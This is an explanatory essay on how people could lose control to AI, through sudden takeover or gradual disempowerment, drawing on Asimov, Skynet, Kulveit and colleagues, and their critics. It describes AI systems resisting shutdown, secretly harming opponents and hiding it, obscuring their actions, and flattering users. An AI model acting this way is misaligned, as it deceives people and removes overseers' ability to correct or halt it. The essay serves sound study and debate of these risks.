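# Sudden AI takeover and gradual loss of human control: could a peaceful transition to machine dominance still fail people?

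## Two ways people could lose control to machines

Loss of control to AI means people lose the ability to steer their own affairs as AI systems make more of the world's decisions. Writers mostly picture this happening in one of two ways. In a sudden takeover, AI systems quickly seize decisive power against human resistance. In a handover, people pass decisions to AI systems, either by choosing the transfer as a whole or by drifting into it through many small conveniences. The dangers of a takeover are clear, but a handover is harder to judge because it requires no war or disaster and might make many people richer.

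Fiction has a famous case of each. In the *Terminator* films, which began in 1984, a computer network called Skynet runs America's defences and becomes self-aware. When its operators try to shut it down, it starts a nuclear war and sends robots after the survivors. In Isaac Asimov's 1950 short story "The Evitable Conflict", machines gain control peacefully. By 2052, four giant computers, the Machines, are successfully managing the economies of the Earth's four regions. Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, worries about small errors in their output and suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, a movement that wants people back in charge. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin thinks the Machines make the errors deliberately, each one slightly harming somebody connected with the Society, so that they can go on guiding humanity for its own good. She thinks they keep this secret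 because people would resist if they knew. Byerley is appalled, but Calvin accepts it because she believes economic and natural forces always decided most of humanity's future, and the Machines manage those forces better.

The two stories are more alike than they look. In the second *Terminator* film, the US government has already removed human decisions from strategic defence before Skynet turns against anyone, so the takeover depends on control that people had already handed over. The Machines, though kind, secretly work against the people who want to overrule them.

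The idea that people could lose control to machines gradually is older than the word "robot", which comes from a 1920 play about a robot revolt. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) begins its history with Samuel Butler, an English novelist who raised the prospect of machines dominating humanity in 1863. In his letter to a New Zealand newspaper, people become a little more subservient to their machines every day, without any uprising, and the machines end up treating them roughly as a good owner treats a horse or a dog. Butler thought people would probably be better off that way, but he still called for war on the machines. He argued that anyone who thought such a war impossible had already conceded that the servitude had begun.

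The mathematician Alan Turing took up Butler's idea in a 1951 talk and expected machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned that if a machine acts too fast for people to step in before it has finished, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. In a 2000 essay in *Wired*, the computer scientist Bill Joy reprinted an argument from the manifesto of the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski. Kaczynski argued that people would come to depend on machines until switching them off amounted to suicide, even though people would not knowingly give machines all the power and machines would not seize it. In both Butler's and Kaczynski's accounts, people survive but have difficulty regaining control.

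### What it means to be in control

Most definitions in this field concern control *over AI systems*. One example comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the 30 countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit commissioned, according to the House of Lords Library. It defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues argue that this is the wrong starting point, because people ultimately care about things like food, shelter and friendship, and control over machines matters only as far as it helps with those. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve those goals reliably. They define a goal as a state of the world, or a set of such states, that somebody wants.

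On this definition, nobody controls whether they win an honest lottery, because nobody can win one reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise either, because it will come whatever anyone does. The same is true of peace and plenty in Asimov's story. The people of 2052 want both and have both, but they don't control either, because they would have them whatever they chose and could not get something else if they preferred it.

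Chin and colleagues list four things that anyone in control must have, whether that is a person, a firm or humanity as a whole, and a delivery company shows how they work:

- The company must be able to set goals and re-set them. If bad weather closes a road, it has to be able to send the parcels some other way, or decide that they will be late.
- It needs a working control loop: it senses what is going on (where are the trucks?), decides what to do, acts, and then looks again.
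- It needs enough capacity to cope with what the world throws at it. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called this requisite variety. What counts is the capacity the company actually uses, so trucks that it owns but never sends out are no help.
- Its parts must pull in roughly the same direction. The drivers have goals of their own, and the company uses rules and bonuses to keep those goals in line with its own while the drivers are at work. Whether a driver wants to learn the guitar at the weekend doesn't matter.

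A delivery company controls whether parcels arrive on time, while its drivers control how they drive. Control therefore comes at different levels, from day-to-day operations up through tactics and strategy to the ideals the strategy serves, and a loss at one level need not spread to the next. Chin and colleagues write this as a function *f(g, s)*, which takes a goal *g* and a system *s* for pursuing it and returns yes or no. Somebody is in control of a goal if at least one system available to them makes the answer yes. They can control one goal but not another, even when the second is a sub-goal of the first.

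People can therefore hand a decision to an AI system without losing control. Suppose the delivery company lets an AI system plan its routes. If deliveries improve, and the managers can still set the targets, check the results and replace the planner, the company has probably gained control of what it cares about. (Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", the idea that gaining control in one place tends to mean losing some in another.) The company loses control if one of the four requirements fails, for example if the managers can no longer tell whether the routes serve the firm, or if they give up on goals the planner cannot handle.

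People can also lose control without any machine gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts flooded with AI-generated fake evidence. Judges become less able to find out what happened, even though no AI system runs the court.

Chin and colleagues consider two versions of Calvin's point that people never had control to lose. One is simply that nobody can lose what they never had. The other comes from social theorists who hold that control is a fantasy because outsiders can disturb a political or economic system but never command it. Chin and colleagues answer that the alternatives these theorists recommend, such as watching how a system works and shaping the conditions around it, already count as control in their sense, which is imperfect but meaningful. Without the word "control", we couldn't distinguish a government that can steer its economy somewhat from one that can't steer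 it at all. This seems a good answer to both the theorists and Calvin, since an electorate at the mercy of economic forces can still throw out a government and try another policy, while Byerley has no equivalent option against the Machines.

The definition is weaker where Chin and colleagues leave "plausibly" and "reliably" to the context and to whoever sets the goals. People who had limited their goals to what the machines would help with might then score well, because they would achieve most of them, while having very little say. The rule against foregone conclusions catches some of these cases but probably not all.

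### Active and passive, decisive and accumulative

Two pairs of terms now describe how people could lose control to AI systems. The first pair, passive and active loss of control, distinguishes cases by what the systems do. In the *International AI Safety Report*, passive loss of control begins when people delegate important decisions to AI systems, which then decide too fast, or in too complex or opaque a way, for anyone to oversee them properly. It could also happen when people are able to oversee the systems but stop because they trust them and have no duty to check. One basis for this worry is research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations complacently. Another is competition, since a firm or government in a race may delegate more than it would otherwise choose to. In active loss of control, the AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for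 instance by obscuring what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down.

Active loss can happen by accident in training, or someone can cause it deliberately. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions a founding figure of modern machine learning who has argued that "we should not resist succession" by AI. It also describes how one motivated person with a capable enough system could give control away by instructing the system to resist interference and ignore all later requests, a choice that could bind everyone else.

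Researchers have so far paid most attention to active loss of control that nobody intended. For example, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) keeps the active/passive distinction but covers only unintended active loss, under the name "loss of control from power-seeking AI". A large share of the literature on "loss of control" is therefore not about peaceful handover.

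Active loss of control can happen without violence. Asimov's Machines are active because they damage their opponents and hide it, but nobody gets seriously hurt. Passive loss could also be quick, for example if an army at war adopted automated targeting within a month and its officers stopped checking the results.

Kasirzadeh's terms, "decisive" and "accumulative", describe how the harm builds up. On the decisive hypothesis, the risk comes from abrupt, large-scale events that lead to human extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's potential. The standard illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which eliminates people so that they can't switch it off. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a trigger, perhaps a modest one, causes an irreversible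 collapse.

Kasirzadeh takes the steps of the second route from systems analysis. A small disturbance spreads through connected systems, the effects amplify one another, and at some threshold the whole network collapses. In an example set in 2040, AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, hackers exploit household devices to attack power grids, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society may recover a little between shocks, but it becomes more fragile overall.

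Kasirzadeh's scenario is gradual, but it is still very different from "The Evitable Conflict". Her society gets visibly worse and then collapses. In a peaceful handover, institutions keep working, perhaps better than before, while people lose the ability to direct them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reviews the definitions in use and groups Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk with gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small handovers, which Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025. The grouping is fair in that both processes are gradual. But evidence that societies can collapse under accumulating shocks does little to show whether people can lose control of a society while it prospers.

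### Speed, welfare and the way back

Definitions also differ on whether a loss has to be permanent to count. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Barrett and colleagues quote it, refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", a loss that could be temporary. The *International AI Safety Report* counts only scenarios with "no clear path to regaining control". Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found the same split when it surveyed definitions. Some cover failures that already happen, while others cover only very advanced AI. Apollo's own scheme has three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

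Defining loss of control as permanent rules out, by definition, any case in which people take control back. It is better to consider recoverability, meaning whether people who have handed over control still have a realistic way to retake it, separately from how quickly control passed and how people fare afterwards. None of the three determines the others, as the examples below, most of them invented, show.

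| How control passes, and how people fare | People can take it back | People cannot take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Suddenly; people are worse off | Skynet: billions die, but the human resistance wins the war | Bostrom's paperclip maker eliminates humanity |
| Suddenly; people are as well off or better off | In a market panic, a government gives AI systems emergency powers; they calm the markets and parliament ends the arrangement | AI systems seize power in a bloodless week, then provide generously for everyone, and nobody can remove them |
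| Gradually; people are worse off | A benefits agency slides into relying on software that flags innocent claimants for fraud, then scraps it | Kasirzadeh's accumulative route: years of smaller harms, then a collapse |
| Gradually; people are as well off or better off | The delivery company's AI planner beats the old human planners, who still work there and could step back in | "The Evitable Conflict" |

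The best-known story of machine takeover, Skynet's, belongs in the left-hand column. Skynet kills most of humanity but loses because the survivors have an obvious enemy and a strong reason to fight. The Machines kill nobody, and their story ends with no sign that anyone will ever overrule them.

The table shows only that each combination is possible, not how common each would be. In practice, the three may well occur together to some extent. Cases can also move between cells. If the delivery company's human planners retire and nobody replaces them, that example moves from the left column to the right one without any newsworthy event. Welfare can also change, since the generous rulers of the bloodless week might change their policy in the second year, when it would be too late to object.

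### What counts as a catastrophe

Writers on AI risk and ordinary speakers disagree about the bottom right-hand cell. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment as the permanent loss of humanity's meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and of any realistic means of restoring it. The paper says this could happen "despite continued biological survival and material prosperity", and lists it with extinction and irreversible collapse as an existential endpoint. By that definition, the world of "The Evitable Conflict" may have suffered an existential catastrophe that almost none of its inhabitants would have noticed.

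In everyday speech, a catastrophe is a disaster, usually sudden, in which many people suffer. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose definition of existential risk Kasirzadeh adopts, wants to keep part of this ordinary meaning. For Ord, an existential catastrophe is "a single decisive event", the moment at which humanity failed. Kasirzadeh replaces the single event with damage that accumulates and ends in a collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki's definition requires only the permanent loss, which can happen without a single event or a collapse.

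Bostrom's older definition covers the extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for *desirable* future development. Such life arguably includes machines that people built, so a handover to AI systems that went on to create a splendid civilisation, with contented people in it, might not be a catastrophe under this definition.

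There is a reasonable case for using the word more widely. An irreversible loss removes the chance to correct anything later. If the Machines' idea of what is good for people turned out to be wrong in a way that only showed after a century, nobody could do anything about it. The case against is that this describes only exposure to harm. Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, a state of a system that can lead to harm, from the loss that may follow. Barrett and colleagues report that most writers treat losing control as a hazard, but they cite one who counts it as a psychological harm in its own right. That position is somewhat hard to apply to Asimov's Machines, which keep their secret so that people will not be upset. People who do not know they have lost control cannot be distressed by it.

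Any harm in the bottom right-hand cell must therefore be the loss of self-direction itself, felt or not. Whether that loss makes a life worse depends on which theory of human welfare is right. The word "catastrophe" tends to hide this question because it evokes the horror of mass death, even for a future that may contain none. A forecaster who gives some probability of "existential catastrophe" from AI may be including worlds in which everybody is safe and well fed.

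## The argument that institutions stop serving people once they no longer need them

Asimov's Machines look after people because their makers built them to. Most markets and ministries also serve people tolerably well, although nobody built such a duty into them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is largely because they cannot run without people. If AI systems take over the work, that reason disappears, and institutions may drift away from what people want even if no AI system plots against anybody. The paper first appeared in January 2025 and was presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning later that year. Much of the later debate about peaceful loss of control starts from it.

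### Six premises

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that economies, governments and other large systems are currently fairly well aligned with people. They use "alignment" for both institutions and AI systems, to mean how far either gives people what they want. They don't claim that these systems are just, or that anything guarantees their alignment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, endorses the argument but considers this starting claim generous. He thinks institutions do a terrible job much of the time, and that people get by because modern economies produce so much surplus that they can waste some of it.

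The next premise concerns what keeps institutions aligned with people. People influence institutions explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy, and implicitly because institutions run on human work and thought. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen it missing. This is also a difficulty for the argument, since there is no society without human labour to compare with ours. The nearest cases are states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes, and they still need people for nearly everything except revenue.

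The argument depends mostly on the third premise. If institutions rely less on human work and thought, people's implicit influence weakens directly. Their explicit influence also weakens, because a strike has little force against an employer who can replace the strikers with software, as does a boycott by consumers who have little money.

Voting is harder to fit into this argument. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about companies that AI agents would run for human owners, says in answer to the worry that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may continue, but they expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law is, until voting changes little. The legal paper is right that nothing in the argument implies people would lose the vote. But a vote works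 only if officials carry out the result, and the argument is about what would still make them do so when they need nothing from the voters.

This premise has a gap, because an institution that no longer needs people loses one reason to serve them without gaining a reason to neglect them. Most rich countries already support many people who will never work again, although those people can vote and have relatives who work. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) notes that partnerships between species often break down when one partner stops needing the other. Mohseni also cites Barnett's argument that an AI which no longer needs people has less reason to harm them as well.

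The fourth premise of Kulveit and colleagues is that institutions already reward some things that are bad for people. AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. For example, a media company that earns more when its users can't stop scrolling could use AI to search for whatever keeps each user hooked. The fifth premise is that economies, cultures and states influence one another, so failure in one can make the others worse. The last is that if all three fail together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

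That conclusion doesn't follow from dependence alone, since people can delegate and stay in control, as the delivery company does with its route planner. Sienicki and Sienicki think that acts of delegation that are each reasonable become dangerous when together they weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions and revise objectives.

### Economies, cultures and states

Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century. The American economy therefore consists mostly of people making things for other people. Coffee is available in rich countries because farmers, hauliers and baristas work for wages, and customers can pay for it because they earn wages too.

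Earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. AI systems increasingly do both, so people may have no harder jobs to move up to. Firms that insist on human oversight will decide more slowly than rivals that don't. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train, and employing one means paying payroll taxes and meeting safety rules. Expecting machines to replace people can also speed up the replacement. If students expect machines to do all translation, few will train as translators, and agencies will turn to machines sooner. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment.

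It is less clear where the money would go. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that income no longer paid as wages would go to the human owners of capital, such as shareholders, and that governments could tax anything AI systems earned for themselves. A co-author of the paper he was criticising replied that people can receive income in name only. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, descends from customs collectors of around the 13th century, when the monarch had a lot of say over the money. It still collects in the King's name, but he now has almost no say over it. The example illustrates the difference between owning something and controlling it, though British monarchs lost the money to other people rather than to machines.

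Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a set of ideas and customs that compete to spread. Useful ones, such as recipes or ways of settling disputes, help the communities that adopt them and so spread with those communities. Harmful ones can spread too, but only up to a point. For example, a sect that forbids its members to have children must keep recruiting or die out. If AI systems can create, pass on and consume culture themselves, an idea could keep spreading even if it ruined its human followers.

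Kulveit and colleagues' example of culture spreading through machines is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text went into the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out Sydney-like behaviour in other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Kulveit and colleagues say that the harm was small. The case shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another through public writing. But people spread this one because they found Sydney fascinating, so it is weak evidence for a culture that no longer needs a human audience.

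Davidson expects the audience to keep culture in check, because people will see that those who let AI-made entertainment ruin them do badly, and will copy those who are flourishing. The reply from the paper's side is that this takes people's preferences as given, although culture largely shapes them. Whoever produces most of the culture can change what the audience wants. Davidson replied that people would still own the AI systems producing it. That helps only if the owners care how the material affects its audience, and in another reply someone pointed out that people already produce clickbait for money.

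States depend on people for taxes, for soldiers and police, and for the officials who apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive. A government that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Soldiers also limit what a government can do, because they come from the population and may refuse to fire on it. AI systems could supply the revenue and the force, and surveillance could let the state break up a protest before it starts. Governments would have many reasons to adopt such systems, including fear of falling behind other countries and the prospect of officials who never take bribes.

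Mowshowitz doubts that taxes matter much here, and this seems right, since many Americans vote despite paying no federal income tax. Mowshowitz puts more weight on people's ability to rebel or to stop working. This version of the argument about states is stronger because it explains why even dictators have had to keep most of their subjects alive and productive. But it also implies that the danger would come later, because machines would have to be able to replace soldiers and police as well as office workers.

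### How repairing one system can weaken another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections people usually expect to keep these systems in check can also spread harm between them. Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, but tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence both legislation and public attitudes to smoking. If companies gain by replacing people with AI, they will have a reason to spend some of the gains on making the law and the public more favourable to it.

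Davidson asks why the three systems wouldn't reinforce one another in the good direction, since they start out fairly good. People with money would support a culture that suited them, and both would help keep the state accountable. One author answered that the systems could just as easily reinforce one another in the bad direction, which is a weak reason. The paper gives a better one, which is that the pressure to replace people acts on all three systems at once, so none is free of it and able to correct the others. How much this matters depends on how much economic importance people lose.

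The argument's best example is redistribution. Suppose AI systems take most jobs, and the government taxes the AI companies to pay every citizen a generous allowance. Incomes recover, and by most economic measures the problem is over. But the government used to need its citizens to be productive because it relied on their taxes, and they could put pressure on it by refusing to work. Now its revenue comes from the companies, and citizens rely on the government for their living. The policy has made people's incomes depend on how well the state is aligned with their interests, at a time when it has fewer reasons to be. A government that wanted to ban a protest movement would once have risked a general strike, but now it would risk very little and could threaten to stop the protesters' allowances.

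*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) concludes that governments should pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive. (Tokens are the small units of text that language models process.) Early legislation would help, but a later parliament could repeal it.

Davidson suggests instead that the state give everyone a sum of money from taxes on AI, require them by law to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have their own incomes, and the state would not have to renew the payments each year. The paper's defenders answered that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. Davidson asked why this should be more worrying than it is today, when savings already depend on the state. They replied that a worker who loses his savings can earn more, but in a world without jobs everyone would be like a pensioner, who may starve if he loses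 his pension.

Davidson's scheme still looks better than an annual allowance, because a government would have to seize people's property to make them destitute, which is more conspicuous than letting a payment lapse. But the scheme wouldn't restore the leverage people had when they were needed.

### From a smaller share to no share

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay as well off or become better off, but their share of influence shrinks. They compare this to many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. A state could likewise reduce crime and improve public services while leaving citizens no effective means to change its course.

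In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even their basic needs or freedoms. They might be unable to afford land and energy even if the economy is enormous. Entertainment could still be cheap and plentiful, because producing it mostly takes computing power. In the political version, people live under laws too complicated to understand, and the state treats human judgement as a security risk.

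People can get richer even as their share of income shrinks. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold while people's share of income falls from all of it to 1%. People are then ten times richer and can buy more of anything factories can make more of. But nobody can make much more land. If AI-run businesses spend the same fraction of their income on land as people do, its price rises a thousandfold with total spending, and people can afford a hundredth of what they had. Food and housing both need land. This competition for scarce necessities turns relative economic disempowerment into absolute disempowerment.

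For this step to happen, AI systems, or businesses that nobody really directs, must have large incomes of their own and want the same scarce things as people, and governments must let them outbid the population even though a rule reserving some farmland would prevent it. In 2018, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered a version of this in which competition from AI makes necessities unaffordable and leaves people too weak to protect their property. But Kulveit and colleagues write almost entirely about what "might" or "could" happen at this stage. It is the least well supported part of their argument, and the fall in people's *share* of influence is much easier to believe.

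Kulveit and colleagues quote "What failure looks like", a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which warns that machine learning will increase people's ability to "get what we can measure". For instance, a government that asked AI systems to reduce reported crime might get fewer reports while life got worse. Because the figures would improve, people might not notice the decline in time. Christiano also describes patterns in AI systems that try to expand their own influence and can end in "sudden breakdowns", so a slow loss of control could finish with something much closer to a takeover.

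Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, described a "production web" in 2021, and Kulveit and colleagues quote a later version that Critch wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Companies automate their operations to move faster, and then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those are faster too. Eventually the companies supply one another with everything they need. They then no longer depend on people as workers or customers, and have no commercial reason to avoid harming them. Critch identifies a condition that people could watch for, which is whether the automated companies still need human customers. As long as they do, they have a reason to keep those customers alive and solvent.

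In 2024, Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AI in a way that ends in extinction, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. This is a personal estimate, and others who have thought about the same mechanism put the chance far lower.

### Whether some people would stay in charge

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepts that most people could lose their jobs and much of their power, but he doubts that everyone would. He considers a world in which each AI system reliably does what its user wants. Shareholders, directors and officials want to keep their own positions, and they could ask their AI systems whether a proposed change would cost them control. If the answer was yes, they would choose something else. This doesn't require them to cooperate, or to care about anyone else. Greenblatt also thinks they could keep the rest of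 humanity alive at little cost, since he puts the price of feeding everyone at around 1% of GDP today. (Keeping people as comfortable as they are now would of course cost far more.)

A defender of the paper answered by describing a race between two groups. Group A tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Group B tells its AI to do the same, but only in ways that are sure to keep its people in charge. The group with more power at the end of the week survives. Group A wins, but its people are no longer in charge.

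Greenblatt asked why there should be only one survivor, and why B's condition should put it at such a disadvantage. He argued that B's AI could pursue power as A's does, as long as B's people ultimately decide how to use that power. He granted that B might have to delay while it made sure its AI was trustworthy. The disagreement is about whether that delay happens once or recurs. After a single delay, careful groups would lose some ground and then keep up. But if every new generation of AI systems brings another choice between speed and safety, they fall further behind each time.

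One author has defended the claim that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to solve collective problems, but is unsure of it. Such problems might get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together, and nobody has had the chance to find out which. If several small states in an arms race each sent a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might reach a treaty, or they might think of so many clever ways to commit themselves in advance that no treaty would be possible.

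Davidson reaches much the same view as Greenblatt. He finds it hard to see why the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they all lose power, when truthful AI systems would be warning them about it. He guesses that a scenario in which alignment is technically solved but all humans still lose power is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He wrote these notes after a couple of days with the paper and calls them very rough, so the factor of ten is not very reliable.

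In reply, the authors dispute that a few dozen people are in control even now. They expect a government's AI systems to serve the government as an institution, and they think presidents and chief executives often serve their institutions more than they direct them. If the systems obeyed a president personally, that would be a dictatorship, and officials and citizens would resist it. Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't see the institution slipping away from them and change the systems' goals. One author suggested that some would see it and go ahead anyway. A leader might accept a bargain in which he is rich and powerful for a hundred years and his AI does as it pleases afterwards. Others would then have to accept similar bargains to keep up.

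This is at least a concrete way for powerful people to give up control knowingly. It still requires nearly all of them to accept the bargain, or those who refuse to fall too far behind to matter.

The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, made a related objection. Cowen saw no reason to expect AI systems to collude against people, and thought checks and balances between many owners were more likely. Mowshowitz replies that the argument involves no collusion. He thinks the real disagreement is over the paper's unstated premise that people will increasingly let AI systems act on their own because supervising them is slow. If that premise is true, a system's nominal human owner may have no practical say in what it does. Otherwise, Greenblatt and Davidson are probably right that somebody stays in charge.

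Their objections weaken the conclusion less than they may seem to, because they bear on whether *everyone* loses control, which the argument about institutions doesn't require. Davidson finds the argument much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose their influence while a few keep theirs. Those few wouldn't have to seize power, because they could let competition run its course. Someone who owns no shares and holds no office would have about as little influence with a billionaire in charge as with a machine. How well he lives may depend more on which of them rules, since a human could treat him better or worse than an indifferent economy would.

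Davidson also tried to build the strongest case he could for total disempowerment, using AI systems that don't seek power but don't quite serve people either. In this scenario, companies make AI systems that flatter their users because flattery sells. People become attached to the systems and start to think that an AI's projects deserve resources. To compete at all, people have to use AI systems that give them a tiny fraction of the value produced and spend the rest on the systems' own aims. Davidson found this scenario more persuasive than he had expected but still unlikely, partly because developers could use millions of AI systems as researchers to improve alignment while it unfolded.

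### Whether people would put up with it

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the main fault in this argument is that its people mostly adapt to whatever happens (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026). He complains that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh in her account of accumulating harms, use only feedback that makes things worse. In real societies, the damage a technology does also provokes people into opposing it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Workers whose jobs AI threatens are often highly skilled, and may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were. American screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules on the use of AI.

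Jedlička expects two political camps to form, one made up of the AI companies and everybody whose living depends on them, and the other of people who have lost work or independence. Countries would also take different paths. The European Union might protect workers, and the Chinese Communist Party might restrict whatever threatened its own power, so a uniform loss of control across the world is unlikely. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the *expectation* of very powerful AI causes enough upheaval to redirect its development. This could happen before anyone builds such a system.

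The criticism is largely fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, but mainly to explain how AI-powered police and surveillance could defeat them. They say more about differences between countries. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose citizens have the least influence. That is a reason to doubt that differing national policies would last, though it assumes that the gains from replacing people with AI stay large and that cautious countries can't form a bloc.

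Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived and that a failed revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts them, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. His paper therefore gives reasons to expect a rougher transition, with more chances to change course, but it doesn't show that people would avoid disempowerment.

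People can resist more effectively while institutions still need them. A strike hurts an employer who still needs workers, and a mutiny matters to a government that still needs soldiers. By the logic of Kulveit and colleagues' own argument, resistance is strongest early on, when most people are still employed and the danger looks remote, and weakest once the harm is obvious. Jedlička expects the social forces he describes to work over years or decades. Mowshowitz discusses an estimate that the process could take five to ten years, and thinks the point of no return could come even sooner.

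## Whether people could fare well under machines they do not control

People who strike or riot usually have a grievance. In a hypothetical country where AI systems run the hospitals, businesses and ministries, hardly anyone has one. People are healthy and rich, see plenty of their friends, and tell pollsters that they are content. They still vote every four years, but whatever the result, the systems carry out the policies they expect to make people happiest. When one coastal town voted to keep its fishing harbour, the systems turned it into a swimming beach because they correctly predicted that the townspeople would enjoy it more.

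People faring well under machines they do not control would be an extreme case of relative disempowerment. Whether anything has gone wrong in such a case depends on what makes a life go well and why people should want control.

### How well their lives go

In philosophy, welfare means whatever is good for a person in itself. Wealth doesn't count, because people want it for what it brings. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* both sort theories of welfare into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

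Hedonists think that only pleasure and suffering matter. On this view, the townspeople are better off with the beach, and losing an effective vote harms them only if it upsets them. A hedonist would have some reason to hide the loss, as Asimov's Machines do. The usual objection to hedonism comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined an experience machine that would give its users any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. This objection has less force here, because the townspeople really swim and their friends are real.

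Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, whether or not they know they got it. A woman who wants her country to govern itself is therefore worse off under the machines, even if she dies believing that her vote counted. Her neighbour, who wanted only a warm sea and a quiet life, is no worse off. On this theory, how well people in the country fare depends on how many of them want to decide things for themselves, and how much they want that compared with health and money.

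The systems could improve the result by changing what people want. Suppose that after the vote they filled the local news with pictures of children swimming, and within a year most residents said they had always wanted a beach. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying a preference an AI system has induced is not the same as flourishing. Economists often take people's preferences as given because they don't want to tell anyone how to live, but this makes much less sense when the system being assessed has produced those preferences. The paper also describes a subtler danger, in which an AI assistant faithfully pursues its user's stated aim while making the user less and less able to change that aim.

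A preference can't be dismissed just because somebody else shaped it, though, since parents and schools shape preferences all the time. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) traces the practice back to Aristotle, who thought moral education should train people's desires through habit, and points out that modern institutions deliberately teach fairness and tolerance. *A New Theory of Value* says a preference should be informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. One could tell the townspeople exactly how the publicity worked and then ask them again. If they still preferred the beach, it would be fair to count the preference, since plenty of adults are glad that somebody made them learn the piano. If they changed their minds, their satisfaction would count for much less. The test is hard to run in this country, because the systems that shaped the preference would also be giving the explanation.

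Objective list theorists think some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The Happier Lives Institute gives success, friendship, knowledge, virtuous behaviour and health as the classic items. The country does well on health and friendship, but knowledge is more doubtful. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People can still succeed on a small scale, by learning the cello or raising happy children, but nobody can found a party that changes the law.

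Self-direction isn't among those classic items, though some lists include something like it. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities includes control over one's environment, which covers taking part in politics, and she denies that plenty of one capability can make up for the lack of another. Other list theorists allow such trade-offs and could say that the country's people lack something important but still have better lives than most people today.

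It also matters how much self-direction people had before. A single vote hardly ever decides a national election, and many people already live under governments they can't vote out, so each resident of the town may have lost little individually. Together the residents have lost much more, because they could once have kept their harbour if enough of them wanted to. It isn't obvious that a loss to the group makes each member's life worse, except for those who cared about belonging to a people that governs itself.

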